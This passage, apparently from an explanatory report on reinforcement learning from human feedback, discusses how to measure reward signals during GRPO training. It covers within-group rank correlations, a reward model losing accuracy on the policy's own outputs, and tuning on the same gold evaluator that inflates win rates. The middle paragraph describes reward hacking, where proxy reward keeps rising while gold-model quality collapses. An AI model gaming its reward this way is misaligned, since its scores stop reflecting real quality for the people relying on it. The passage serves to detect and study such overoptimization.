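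Rank correlations between signals show which ones will rank responses similarly, as format and length did in Yuan and colleagues' mathematics run. Developers should calculate these correlations within each group and then average them over prompts. Otherwise, two signals may seem to agree only because both give higher scores to easy prompts, a difference that doesn't affect the advantages in GRPO. Developers can also correlate each signal with the final advantage to see its actual influence.

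These measurements need repeating as the policy changes. In the Pythia summary experiment, the reward model's accuracy on the policy's own responses fell towards 50%, the level of random guessing, under Dr. GRPO. The reward model's scores kept rising while the gold model's scores peaked at a KL divergence of about 100 and then collapsed, so only an evaluator outside the reward could show when to stop training.

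That evaluator is less independent once developers use it to choose settings. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* tuned every method by the gold model's win rate and then reported the same measure, so all the win rates are probably somewhat too high. In *Judging the Judges*, GPT-4o mini scored the HealthBench answers and was also one of the two training judges in the experiments with certainty weights. A different judge or human ratings would be a better test.
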